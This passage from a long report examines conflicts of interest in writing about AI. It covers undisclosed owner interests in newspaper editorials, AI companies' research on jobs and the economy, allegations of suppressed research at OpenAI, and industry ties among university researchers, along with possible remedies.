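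The other side has interests as well. The American Medical Association represents doctors, whose incomes depend partly on rules that require a human in the loop. Its chief executive, John Whyte, insisted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. His question addressed a stronger claim than the *JAMA* authors had made, which was only that AI would be ready for some workflows. The association also had its own framework on the role of doctors to promote that week. A doctor's salary is a conflict of interest in this argument, though few journalists would think to mention it.

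Prasad thought the anger at this article was selective, because most of *JAMA*'s essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would welcome a rebuttal by an author without a conflict alongside every conflicted article, as long as the journal applied the rule to drugs and devices too. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's experiment with a second, unconflicted adviser lends this idea some support. Finding the second author would be hard, since doctors and AI investors both have something to lose in this dispute.

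### Editorials in Jeff Bezos's newspaper

An editorial gives the newspaper's own view and usually has no byline, so any disclosure has to come from the newspaper rather than from a note about the author. The most important interest is often the owner's. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon, has owned *The Washington Post* since 2013. In *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*, an investigation for the American broadcaster NPR, Folkenflik (2025) found three editorials in two weeks of October 2025 that took positions favourable to Bezos's interests without mentioning those interests.

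One editorial criticised officials in Washington, D.C., for delaying approval of self-driving cars, and its headline called safety "a phony excuse". Less than three weeks earlier, Zoox, a driverless car company that Amazon owns, had announced that Washington would be its next market. Another editorial praised the army's plans for very small nuclear reactors. Amazon had bought a stake in X-energy, which develops small reactors that could power Amazon's data centres. A third defended President Trump's demolition of part of the White House to make room for a ballroom that Amazon had helped pay for.

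After Bill Grueskin, who teaches journalism at Columbia University, asked the *Post* about Amazon's donation, the paper added a sentence about it to the ballroom editorial but did not tell readers that it had changed the text. Neither the paper nor its opinion editor, Adam O'Neal, replied to NPR's detailed questions.

NPR did not find that Bezos had ordered or even read the editorials. Earlier in the year he had told the opinion section to concentrate on personal liberties and free markets, and a page with those priorities would probably favour driverless cars whoever owned it. Amazon is also in so many businesses that a newspaper that supports free markets will often agree with it by chance. But the *Post*'s reporters routinely disclose Bezos's interests, and so did earlier opinion editors. Ruth Marcus, a former deputy editor of the editorial page, said that "we never knowingly failed to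 disclose" such conflicts. The media critic Dan Kennedy, in *The Washington Post runs three editorials failing to disclose Jeff Bezos’ conflicts* (Kennedy), regards disclosure as the standard remedy for owners with many businesses. Disclosure would have added one sentence to each editorial and given Washington residents wondering whether driverless cars were safe a reason to look for a second opinion.

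### Paid campaigns and the law

Companies and investors can also pay for attention openly. Leading the Future, an American political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

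American law requires Leading the Future to disclose more about its donors than Public First Action. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must put its name on its advertisements and report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Public First Action is a type of non-profit that generally does not have to disclose its donors publicly, and people know about Anthropic's gift because the company announced it. Leading the Future has an affiliated non-profit of the same type, which pays for advertising about AI policy.

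The main federal guidance for paid influencers comes from the Federal Trade Commission, which expects anyone paid to endorse a product to say so clearly. The guidance concerns goods and services, so it would cover an influencer whom an AI company pays to recommend its chatbot, but it does not clearly cover one paid to argue for a law. It also does not cover an op-ed such as Schmidt's, which recommends a policy that would make his shares more valuable.

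### Op-eds written with AI

Newspapers have lately paid more attention to whether contributors use AI to write. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised the Treasury's interventions in the bond market in an op-ed for *The Wall Street Journal*. After readers suspected that AI had written it, he confirmed that he uses AI for all his writing and compared it to using a calculator. The *Journal*'s Paul Gigot stood by him.

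In *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) ran a month of guest articles from the *Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* through the detection software Pangram. It labelled 10 of the 310 articles as AI-written and 40 more as partly AI-written. Pangram's maker says it wrongly flags one human text in 10,000. At that rate, a false alarm among 310 articles would be unlikely. Other research suggests that detectors are less reliable with authors whose first language is not English. One author whose article was flagged, a university provost from Venezuela, raised this objection and said he had used ChatGPT only to refine a few arguments and check his grammar.

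Contributors do not always follow newspapers' rules on AI. *The New York Times* forbids contributors to draft with AI, and the *Financial Times* bans it from the writing process. *The Washington Post* makes guest writers confirm that they did not create or manipulate their submissions with AI, yet Pangram flagged 17 of its guest articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. Dhawan would like every article to state how its author used AI.

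A note saying who chose an article's words would not reveal a conflict of interest. An investor can write every sentence himself and still profit if readers believe him. Knowing which government bonds Druckenmiller held that week would help readers judge his argument against the Treasury far more than such a note would.

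## AI companies' research on jobs and the economy

Government statisticians can count how many bookkeepers have jobs, but they cannot see what bookkeepers ask ChatGPT to do. OpenAI has records of those requests. Researchers outside the AI companies have mostly had to rely on surveys, which depend on people describing their chatbot use accurately. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's First Study On ChatGPT Usage*, OpenAI's own economists and a Harvard economist wrote the first paper to draw directly on the company's user data. Anthropic publishes similar research on its model, Claude.

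Both companies sell AI to employers, so they gain from research showing that it saves time. They also want to avoid a political backlash, so they gain from research showing that it does not destroy jobs. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because an employer who needs fewer hours of work may pay for fewer.

### OpenAI's figures on time saved and jobs at risk

OpenAI's best-known finding, from *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), is that its business customers' staff save 40 to 60 minutes a day. The report used usage records and a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. The workers estimated the savings themselves by guessing how long each task would have taken without AI, which nobody had timed.

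The average also covers only "active" days, when people used ChatGPT. Someone who saves 50 minutes a day on three days of a five-day week saves an average of 30 minutes per working day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) mentioned the survey in its first sentence, but the headline presented workers' estimates as a finding and used the top of the range.

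The figure is still plausible. It amounts to 8 to 12 per cent of an eight-hour day, and workplace experiments have usually found productivity gains of 15 to 30 per cent on the tasks tested. OpenAI's advice to customers is harder to justify. Workers who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits, a measure of usage, as those who reported saving nothing. OpenAI concluded that the benefits "scale directly with depth of use". But people whose work suits AI will both use it more and save more time, so a company that paid for heavier use by everyone else might gain very little.

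OpenAI's main study of employment is more cautious. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorted more than 900 American occupations into four groups. She estimated that 18 per cent of jobs were in occupations at higher risk of automation in the short term. Another 24 per cent were in occupations that would still need people but might employ fewer of them, 12 per cent were in occupations that might grow because of AI, and 46 per cent were in occupations that would probably change less. She stressed that these were not forecasts of job losses.

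Morningstar reported that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk. A journalist could equally have written that 42 per cent were in groups where employment might fall.

Two of the inputs were estimates from OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4: whether each occupation needed a human, for example because the law requires one, and how much more of the work customers would buy if the price fell by 10 per cent. The second estimate can determine whether an occupation grows or shrinks. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for a piece of work by 10 per cent, and the price falls by as much. Employment falls by about 6 per cent if customers buy 4 per cent more (1.04 × 0.9 = 0.936), but rises by about 3.5 per cent if they buy 15 per cent more (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035).

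Richmond called the model's estimates rough but largely consistent with published research. The estimates for teachers ranged from 0.3 to 0.45, where 1 means that a 10 per cent price cut raises demand by 10 per cent. The study she compared them with found 0.72. An estimate that is too low makes the outlook for teachers' jobs look worse, so this is not an obvious case of a company flattering its product. She also checked the groups against ChatGPT records and found about three times as much use in the jobs at highest risk as in those facing less pressure. OpenAI does not know its users' occupations, so she inferred them from the tasks.

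### Anthropic's usage data

Anthropic's main programme is its Economic Index. Software sorts a sample of Claude conversations by task and matches each task to the occupation that usually performs it. The January 2026 edition drew on 2 million conversations and found that AI was mostly helping people with their jobs rather than replacing them, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

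This is less reassuring than it sounds. If AI helps each member of a ten-person team work 25 per cent faster, eight of them can do the work of ten. Whether the other two keep their jobs depends on how much work there is and what their employer decides, and a record of conversations doesn't show either.

For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their usage. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, slightly below the normal American rate of job loss. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60 per cent. People who handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects, though Anthropic acknowledged that enthusiasts may simply delegate more.

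These users were unusual, as Anthropic stated prominently. About 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers, and only 12 per cent were women. Their answers were also self-reported, a weakness shared by OpenAI's time savings. 86 per cent said they worked faster and 68 per cent said they learned more. But an Anthropic experiment described by Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, found that junior engineers who used its coding tool were not much faster and understood the work less well when quizzed. The engineers are not a sample of the survey's respondents, but the experiment is a reason to measure speed and learning as well as asking about them.

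Anthropic has looked for effects on employment in two other studies. In March 2026 its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25. TechInformed noted that Anthropic later corrected a chart in which the labels for two groups of workers were swapped. For the second study, Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard about few layoffs but reduced hiring.

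### The dispute over OpenAI's research

In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. The article drew on four people and internal documents, according to DigiconAsia's *Economist’s real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025). At least two members of the economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham in September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between serious research and working as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

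Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that he did not want staff to avoid hard subjects, but that OpenAI was also putting AI into the world, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024.

*The New York Times* published a second report in April 2026. According to Saunders, unnamed sources told the newspaper that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had stopped or sidelined five projects. The projects concerned AI's environmental impact, the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT, the gap between cities and the countryside, ChatGPT's influence on career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane said on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics."

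The evidence for these claims varies in strength.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | His profile on METR's website |
| He thought the team was becoming an advocacy arm | A farewell message, as described by *Wired*'s sources |
| Kwon wanted OpenAI to take responsibility for outcomes as well as study them | An internal message that *Wired* saw |
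| OpenAI widened its economic research | A statement by a named spokesperson, and later publications |
| OpenAI grew reluctant to publish findings of harm | Unnamed people |
| Lehane stopped or sidelined five projects | Unnamed people; Lehane confirmed only a preference for applied work |

An earlier complaint came from Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after leading its policy research. He wrote publicly that the company's prominence and the many reviews of its output made it hard to publish on everything he cared about. OpenAI disbanded his team, and Fortune (2024) reported that its economic research group was moving elsewhere. The group went to Chatterji. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he reports to Lehane, who made his name managing political crises. OpenAI's economists therefore work under the executive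 responsible for its public image, which gives them a conflict of interest whatever he asks of them.

It is less clear that OpenAI suppressed any results. Every research group turns down projects, and Saunders accepts that long-run forecasts may be premature for such a new technology. Neither he nor the summaries of *Wired*'s article mention managers withholding a finished paper that had an unwelcome conclusion. Drafts and reviewers' comments would show whether managers approved projects and stopped them only after the results came in, which would be selective publication. If the work never started, OpenAI would have had no results to suppress, though the public would still go without the answers.

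Kwon's argument is reasonable, since a company that causes a problem should help solve it, but it does not justify waiting for a solution before publishing, the policy that the newspaper's unnamed sources described. Retraining workers and reforming unemployment insurance are jobs for governments, which need to know about a problem early because OpenAI cannot solve it.

OpenAI published Richmond's study four months after *Wired*'s article. It still credits Cunningham as an author of its public usage data in the suggested citation for *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026).

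### Evidence from outside the companies

The strongest independent evidence of harm concerns young people. American payroll records up to June 2026 show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and thought AI might be partly responsible.

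Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that unemployment had risen less among workers in the jobs most at risk from AI than among those in the safest group. But American unemployment statistics classify people by their last job, so the comparison leaves out a graduate who has never had one, even if AI is the reason no one hired her.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, and RAISE US reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the researchers attributed the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. This is consistent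 with what Anthropic heard from its customers.

However, the size of the gap depends on the assumed trend. If the trend covers 30 million jobs over seven years, assuming growth of 0.8 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent would shrink the gap by about 440,000 jobs, or nearly a third of 1.5 million. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to AI. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) dates the losses in finance, information and professional services to late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. It also mentions companies correcting pandemic over-hiring and streamlining their operations.

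Comparing occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones removes some of these other causes but not all. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that exposed jobs also differ in how much employers over-hired, how easily people can do them from home, and how much they depend on immigrants or suffer from tariffs. A study of Danish records found only small effects on the pay and hours of people who use chatbots, but it doesn't settle the question for America either, partly because a study of existing workers misses people who didn't get hired.

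AI probably accounts for some of the missing jobs, particularly recent entry-level ones, but none of these studies can determine how many. An estimate would require data on which employers adopted AI, when they adopted it, and whom they would otherwise have hired. The AI companies know a good deal about the first two.

### Who gains from Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much of white-collar work. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or even all of a software engineer's work. Anthropic's economists have been more careful. In September they published three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) compares AI's effect in the mildest scenario to the internet's. In the most extreme scenario,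 by 2030 the economy is growing 15.4 per cent a year, cognitive employment (roughly, office and professional work) has fallen by 21.5 per cent, and unemployment has reached 11.9 per cent.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents scenarios that range from an effect like the internet's to an unprecedented upheaval. It assigns them no probabilities and leaves out recessions and financial crises. Readers can enter their own assumptions about AI's abilities, so a sceptic can see which ones produce the alarming result. But such a wide range of scenarios will be hard to prove wrong, and it gives little support to a confident prediction of mass job losses.

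Anthropic could gain if people believe its warnings. Employers and investors may take a prediction that AI will soon do an office worker's job as a claim about how good the product is. Warnings can also lead to regulation that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. David Sacks, while advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks had his own interests as a venture capitalist who wanted lighter regulation.

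His charge fits Anthropic's proposals on employment rather badly. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* lists better economic statistics, a government unit to analyse them and faster unemployment insurance, none of which would burden a smaller rival. The warnings also work against Anthropic's interests, since they antagonised the White House and could frighten the staff who are supposed to adopt its products. Amodei may well believe what he says. OpenAI, which has tended to be more reassuring about jobs, has proposed a 32-hour week and a public wealth fund, so the two companies' policy papers are more alike than their reputations suggest.

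Anthropic's commercial interest is more visible in some of its research than in its warnings. In *The Quiet Displacement*, Bohnsack complains that one of the company's reports opens with the question of whether AI is reducing employment, but that much of it is about why organisations are not using more AI. That discussion gives readers a reason to buy AI products, which Anthropic sells.

The Economic Index can neither confirm nor refute the forecasts. It records what people do with Claude now, not what they do with other companies' models, and the forecasts depend on what future models can do and how quickly employers adopt them. A rise in delegated tasks would make large job losses more plausible, but it could equally mean that people are producing more, or doing things they would never have paid anyone to do.

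Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing results that are in tension with its chief executive's warnings, and others that could hurt sales, such as the engineers' poor understanding. Saunders sees this openness as a real difference from OpenAI, but also as part of Anthropic's brand. He adds that one internal survey of Anthropic's employees became public through a leak.

### Ways to make company research more trustworthy

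Anthropic and OpenAI already offer some of their data for download. Anthropic (2026) published breakdowns by country, region and type of use with its January index. Outsiders can use these files to check the companies' calculations, but not to answer questions that the companies' categories do not cover.

Direct access to company data would help more. In June 2026, OpenAI invited outside economists to propose studies using its data and offered each project $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for an assistant (OpenAI, 2026). By August it had selected 14 researchers or teams. Its list of questions includes some that could be uncomfortable for the company, such as which jobs AI displaces, who is not benefiting, and whether AI increases the power of large firms. OpenAI refuses to share conversations under any circumstances, which is a sensible protection for users.

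The researchers control the design and analysis but must sign a non-disclosure agreement, share intermediate findings and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". The review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are fairly easy to define, but a company could use the fourth to ask that a negative result appear alongside positive ones, or to delay the result until it no longer matters. The review also makes the research less credible, since the people Barrios and colleagues surveyed were much less willing to trust a paper that the supplier of the data could review.

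A contractual right to publish would remove this problem with few drawbacks. OpenAI could have, say, 60 days to identify private information and factual errors, after which the researchers could publish whatever they liked, with the company's objections attached if it wished. The right would help researchers less if they hoped for more data later, because they would still have a reason not to annoy OpenAI. It would also do nothing about projects the company declined to approve, so an outside panel should choose some of the projects.

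Employees are harder to protect, because a company that promises to publish its economists' finished work still decides what they work on and which of them to promote. Having them report to someone other than the head of public affairs would be a first step.

If AI companies registered their studies in advance, everyone could see when one went unpublished. Researchers would record their question, data and method in a public register before looking at the results, as drug companies now do for clinical trials. Massenkoff and McCrory came close to this when, before clear effects had appeared, they published their method for detecting job losses. But a company that watches its users every day may know roughly what a study will find before registering it. Registration would therefore work best for studies that start with a new survey or experiment, because the company couldn't have seen the data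 beforehand. Saunders also notes that drug companies still comply only partly with the rules on publishing trials, even though regulators can punish them.

The most valuable study would combine records that no single organisation holds. A national statistics office could match companies' use of AI with their payrolls, inside a secure system that released only totals, and check whether employers hired fewer beginners after adopting AI. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to supply customers' usage records, and customers would have to agree. The statistics office, which has no commercial interest in the results, would decide what to publish.

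## University researchers with industry ties

Many university researchers have received money, data or jobs from technology companies, though they seem more independent than economists on an AI company's payroll. In the summer of 2026 two American philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose such ties. Most scientific journals already require this, but few philosophy journals do.

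### What the philosophers asked for

Philosophy used to attract little commercial money, but AI companies now hire philosophers and pay others through grants, fellowships and consulting work. For example, Xu (2026) reports in the *China Science Daily* article *Philosophers Call for Journals to Disclose Authors' Industry Ties* that Anthropic's in-house philosophers drew up the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave.

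The letter calls for authors to declare any interest that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* reproduces the list, which covers financial interests (jobs, consultancies, grants and investments) and others such as past affiliations, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. Journals would give authors a standard checklist and publish the answers. Xu adds that the letter also calls for disclosures for articles already in print, and for corrections or retractions where necessary if authors fail to disclose.

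The organisers, O'Connor and Callender, gave their reasons in a separate article, *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. They argue that a company can influence a field without corrupting anyone, by paying for research on questions whose answers suit it. For example, a social media company might fund work on the users who spread misinformation rather than on the platform that carries it. They say that industry has an interest in the results of AI ethics research, but do not claim that it has already captured the field.

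More than 200 people had signed by mid-July, including Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard professor who has written about the tobacco and oil industries' influence on science. *The Journal of Philosophy* promised to consider the proposal.

### Objections to the letter

Some philosophers worried about what the letter would lead to. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, was happy to disclose it but asked whether journals might later refuse papers by people like him. Callender replied that the letter asked for "transparency, not disassociation", though he thought cutting ties was right in special cases such as tobacco. Patrick Lin signed the letter but feared that the forms would become a burden. He doubted he could work out who had sponsored all his conference trips over 20 years.

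Victor Kumar, another philosopher, supports disclosure but thinks the letter misses a larger problem. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (Kumar, 2026), he argues that the vast majority of work in AI ethics is critical of AI and that careers in the field depend on being critical, because journals and grant-makers reward people who find problems. He adds that academics have personal reasons to dislike a technology that writes their students' essays and threatens their status. Kumar is enthusiastic about AI and says he has taken no money from the industry. He disclosed that the John Templeton Foundation helped fund his essay.

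He is probably right that shared opinions and career incentives influence more philosophy articles than company money does. But he supports his claim about the field with a list of critical topics, not a count of articles. An author who writes about algorithmic bias may also conclude that companies can fix it. Callender replied that a few funded researchers can have a large effect. Public and non-profit bodies paid for most of the research that linked smoking to lung cancer, yet the tobacco industry's scientists still spread doubt. If a parliamentary committee hears one expert from each side, it makes little difference how many more experts agree with either one.

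Disclosure would do little about opinions that most of the profession shares, because readers would learn almost nothing from a statement that an author holds them. Editors could do more by choosing some reviewers who disagree with the author.

Kumar also objects that the letter concentrates on industry when other funders have agendas too. His example is the Mellon Foundation, which decided in 2020 to prioritize social justice in all its grants. Ciurria makes a similar complaint about the Koch Foundation, a funder on the political right, in *UnKoch My Philosophy Department* (2025). A rule that covered all outside funding would deal with both.

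### How common the ties are

The best evidence on undisclosed ties comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. O'Connor is one of the paper's four authors, so some of the best evidence for the letter comes from one of its organisers.

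An article counted as tied to industry if at least one author had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or collaborated with its employees within the journal's disclosure period, which ranged from three to five years. By this definition 49 per cent of the articles had a tie, but only 20 per cent disclosed one anywhere, including in the authors' affiliations or the acknowledgements. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie.

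The 49 per cent includes some trivial ties because the definition is broad. Writing one paper with a Microsoft researcher is enough, even if no money was involved, and past collaboration was the most common kind of tie. The figure also leaves out some serious ties because public records are incomplete. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had shown only 14 per cent of the years in which companies had funded those editors. Public records also rarely show shareholdings, consulting fees or unrestricted gifts.

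Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that only 21 per cent of authors had an industry tie, and that the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of company funding and collaboration. But those with ties were often the leading people in the field, and authors who had written six or more of the articles almost always had one. Editors with ties handled 35 per cent of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published articles mentioned the editors' ties. The researchers estimated that only about a fifth of the articles had no industry ties among their authors, editors or reviewers. That estimate is less certain because it relies on 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

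The researchers have not released their data because it would identify individuals. This is a fair reason, but it means outsiders cannot easily check which ties the researchers counted.

A much larger study, Bosten and Kleinberg's *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), analysed 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It found that 27.65 per cent had at least one author who listed a company as an affiliation. In 2024 the share was more than a third. Affiliations are printed under a paper's title, so the figure shows how closely universities and companies work together, not how much authors conceal. It would not count a professor who had a Google grant but listed only a university.

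Other researchers have counted funding directly. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched for funding in the acknowledgements of papers from ten leading AI conferences. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked up the funding of computer scientists at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had written about AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 had at some time received a grant or award from a large technology company. Including past jobs, internships and funding as students raised the number to 32. They could not establish the funding of another 16.

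| Study | Sample | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 social media articles in prominent journals | An author's recent funding, job or collaboration | 49% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 language-processing papers | A company listed as an author's affiliation | 28% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers from ten AI conferences, 2018–2022 | Company funding named in the acknowledgements | 10% |
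| Abdalla and Abdalla | 33 computer scientists who had written on AI ethics | A company grant or award at any time | 58% |

None of these figures measures ties across all research on AI's social effects. The social media result is probably the best guide, because Google, Microsoft and Meta also develop AI and researchers in both fields often need records that companies hold. But ties may be rarer in ordinary journals, because editors of prominent journals favor very large datasets, which companies are best placed to supply. Ties may also be rarer in AI research because researchers can test a chatbot without its maker's help, which is much harder with the software that selects posts for a social media feed.

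The result for language-processing papers applies less well here, since many of those papers are about techniques. Exaggerating the merits of a new translation method may mislead engineers, but is unlikely to mislead a minister about jobs. Abdalla and Abdalla studied a more relevant group of researchers, but there were few of them, they came from four elite universities, and they had published their work on ethics before ChatGPT existed.

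### How ties affect the choice of topics

Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the social media articles into five subjects. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms spread information. This pattern could have arisen because companies preferred research that blamed users or because they supported people who already studied users, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which happened.

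Even that second explanation would change what the public learns. Suppose 50 researchers study users and 50 study platform design, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then funds 25 of those who study users, which lets each of them publish three. There are now 100 papers a year on users and still 50 on design, although nobody has changed a topic or a conclusion. The same four researchers call this industrial selection in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025). They describe a case from heart medicine in which drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs were safe, and the funding often made those scientists prominent.

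Another laboratory can expose falsified results by repeating the work. Repeating the studies in the 100 papers on users would confirm their findings, because they are true, but it wouldn't reveal that papers on platform design are missing. Someone would have to look at the whole field to notice that.

Ties can also affect how researchers design a study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Facebook researchers used a lenient statistical test in 2010 to look for benefits to users' well-being. In a 2024 study of people who gave up the platform before an election, academics working with Meta used a stricter one. A fall in votes for Donald Trump failed the stricter test but would have passed the lenient one. This is weak evidence of bias, since the studies were 14 years apart and a stricter test is good practice when researchers examine many outcomes. But the choice of test can change a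 study's findings, and few readers would notice it.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, classified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and adjusting how the models behave before release. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with risks that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice.

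The universities' share was 6 per cent, hardly better, so companies' reluctance to investigate their own products cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame universities' lack of data on how people use the models. Academic fashion may also matter. The researchers found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they probably missed some.

### The comparison with tobacco companies

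O'Connor and Callender call the funding of convenient research "the tobacco strategy". Abdalla and Abdalla had already compared technology companies with the tobacco industry in detail. In 1954, as evidence that smoking caused lung cancer reached the public, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers. They promised to cooperate with the people who protect public health, and they set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986 that body had spent more than $130 million and paid for nearly 2,600 papers.

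Much of the research that tobacco companies funded was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or that smoking was dangerous. They also looked for research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. The companies privately accepted that smoking caused cancer. The public learned the motive for the funding only when lawsuits in the 1990s exposed internal documents.

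Abdalla and Abdalla found that technology companies had also begun to fund research on ethics as their public image worsened. They cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams before writing on certain topics. Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher, said the company fired her over a paper on the problems of large language models. Both cases involve company employees. There is less evidence about university researchers, though a former member of Google's public relations staff said he had used a professor to influence policy.

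More recent allegations have the same limits. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company had suppressed research on risks to children, including those using its virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions were to protect children's privacy. The claim that OpenAI stopped research on economic harm comes from unnamed people. Nobody has published documents showing that an AI company funded academics to hide a danger it privately accepted, which is what made the tobacco companies' conduct so bad. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intended to influence academia, but they argue that the money distorts research anyway.

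AI also differs from tobacco as a product. It helps people in many ways, so an industry-funded paper that reports a benefit may well be right. Its effects on jobs or politics depend on who uses it and how, whereas the question of whether smoking causes cancer has a single answer. Tobacco companies publicly denied that smoking was harmful, while AI companies publish warnings about their own products, though these may also serve as advertising.

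AI is in one respect harder to study than tobacco was. Doctors could follow smokers for years and count the deaths without help from cigarette companies. Researchers studying whether chatbots change people's political views over several years would benefit greatly from records that only AI companies have.

Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose the comparison with tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because academics who read early drafts had been defensive. This may have worked, but readers thinking about lung cancer will probably judge a Google fellowship more harshly than the evidence about fellowships justifies.

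### The case for working with companies

In their 2025 essay, O'Connor and her colleagues explicitly reject a complete separation of universities from industry. Collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise obtain, and it can carry their ideas into products that people use. Companies also have computing power and staff who know how the systems work. Bosten and Kleinberg credit collaboration between universities and companies with major advances in language processing.

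Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while the US government spent $267 million on grants for research into misinformation and disinformation during Joe Biden's four-year presidency. Most of Meta's money presumably went on building products, but if the company used 0.15 per cent of it to study effects on people, that would roughly match the government's average yearly spending on those grants. If academics refused to work with companies, the companies' own employees would be almost the only people studying their records.

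Outside academics led a research collaboration with Meta on the 2020 American election, but Meta had to approve the experiments. The observer who oversaw the project called this "independence by permission". According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, and reviewers and editors did not know about them. The results may therefore reflect a Facebook with less harmful content than usual.

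In an earlier project, Meta supplied data that left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences it had identified. Several papers had appeared before anyone noticed. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the academics had no other source to check the data against.

Working with a company makes most sense when researchers need its records to answer a question and are free to publish what they find. A philosopher who writes about whether machines can be responsible for their actions does not need a company's records or money. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice can often use an ordinary user account.

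### Which remedies would help

The easiest remedy is to require a disclosure statement. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that the main language-processing conferences add a declaration or checkbox to the submission form. Other fields are tightening their disclosure rules. For example, the largest international society of competition law scholars recently updated its 2018 policy, as Shi reported for the website ProMarket.

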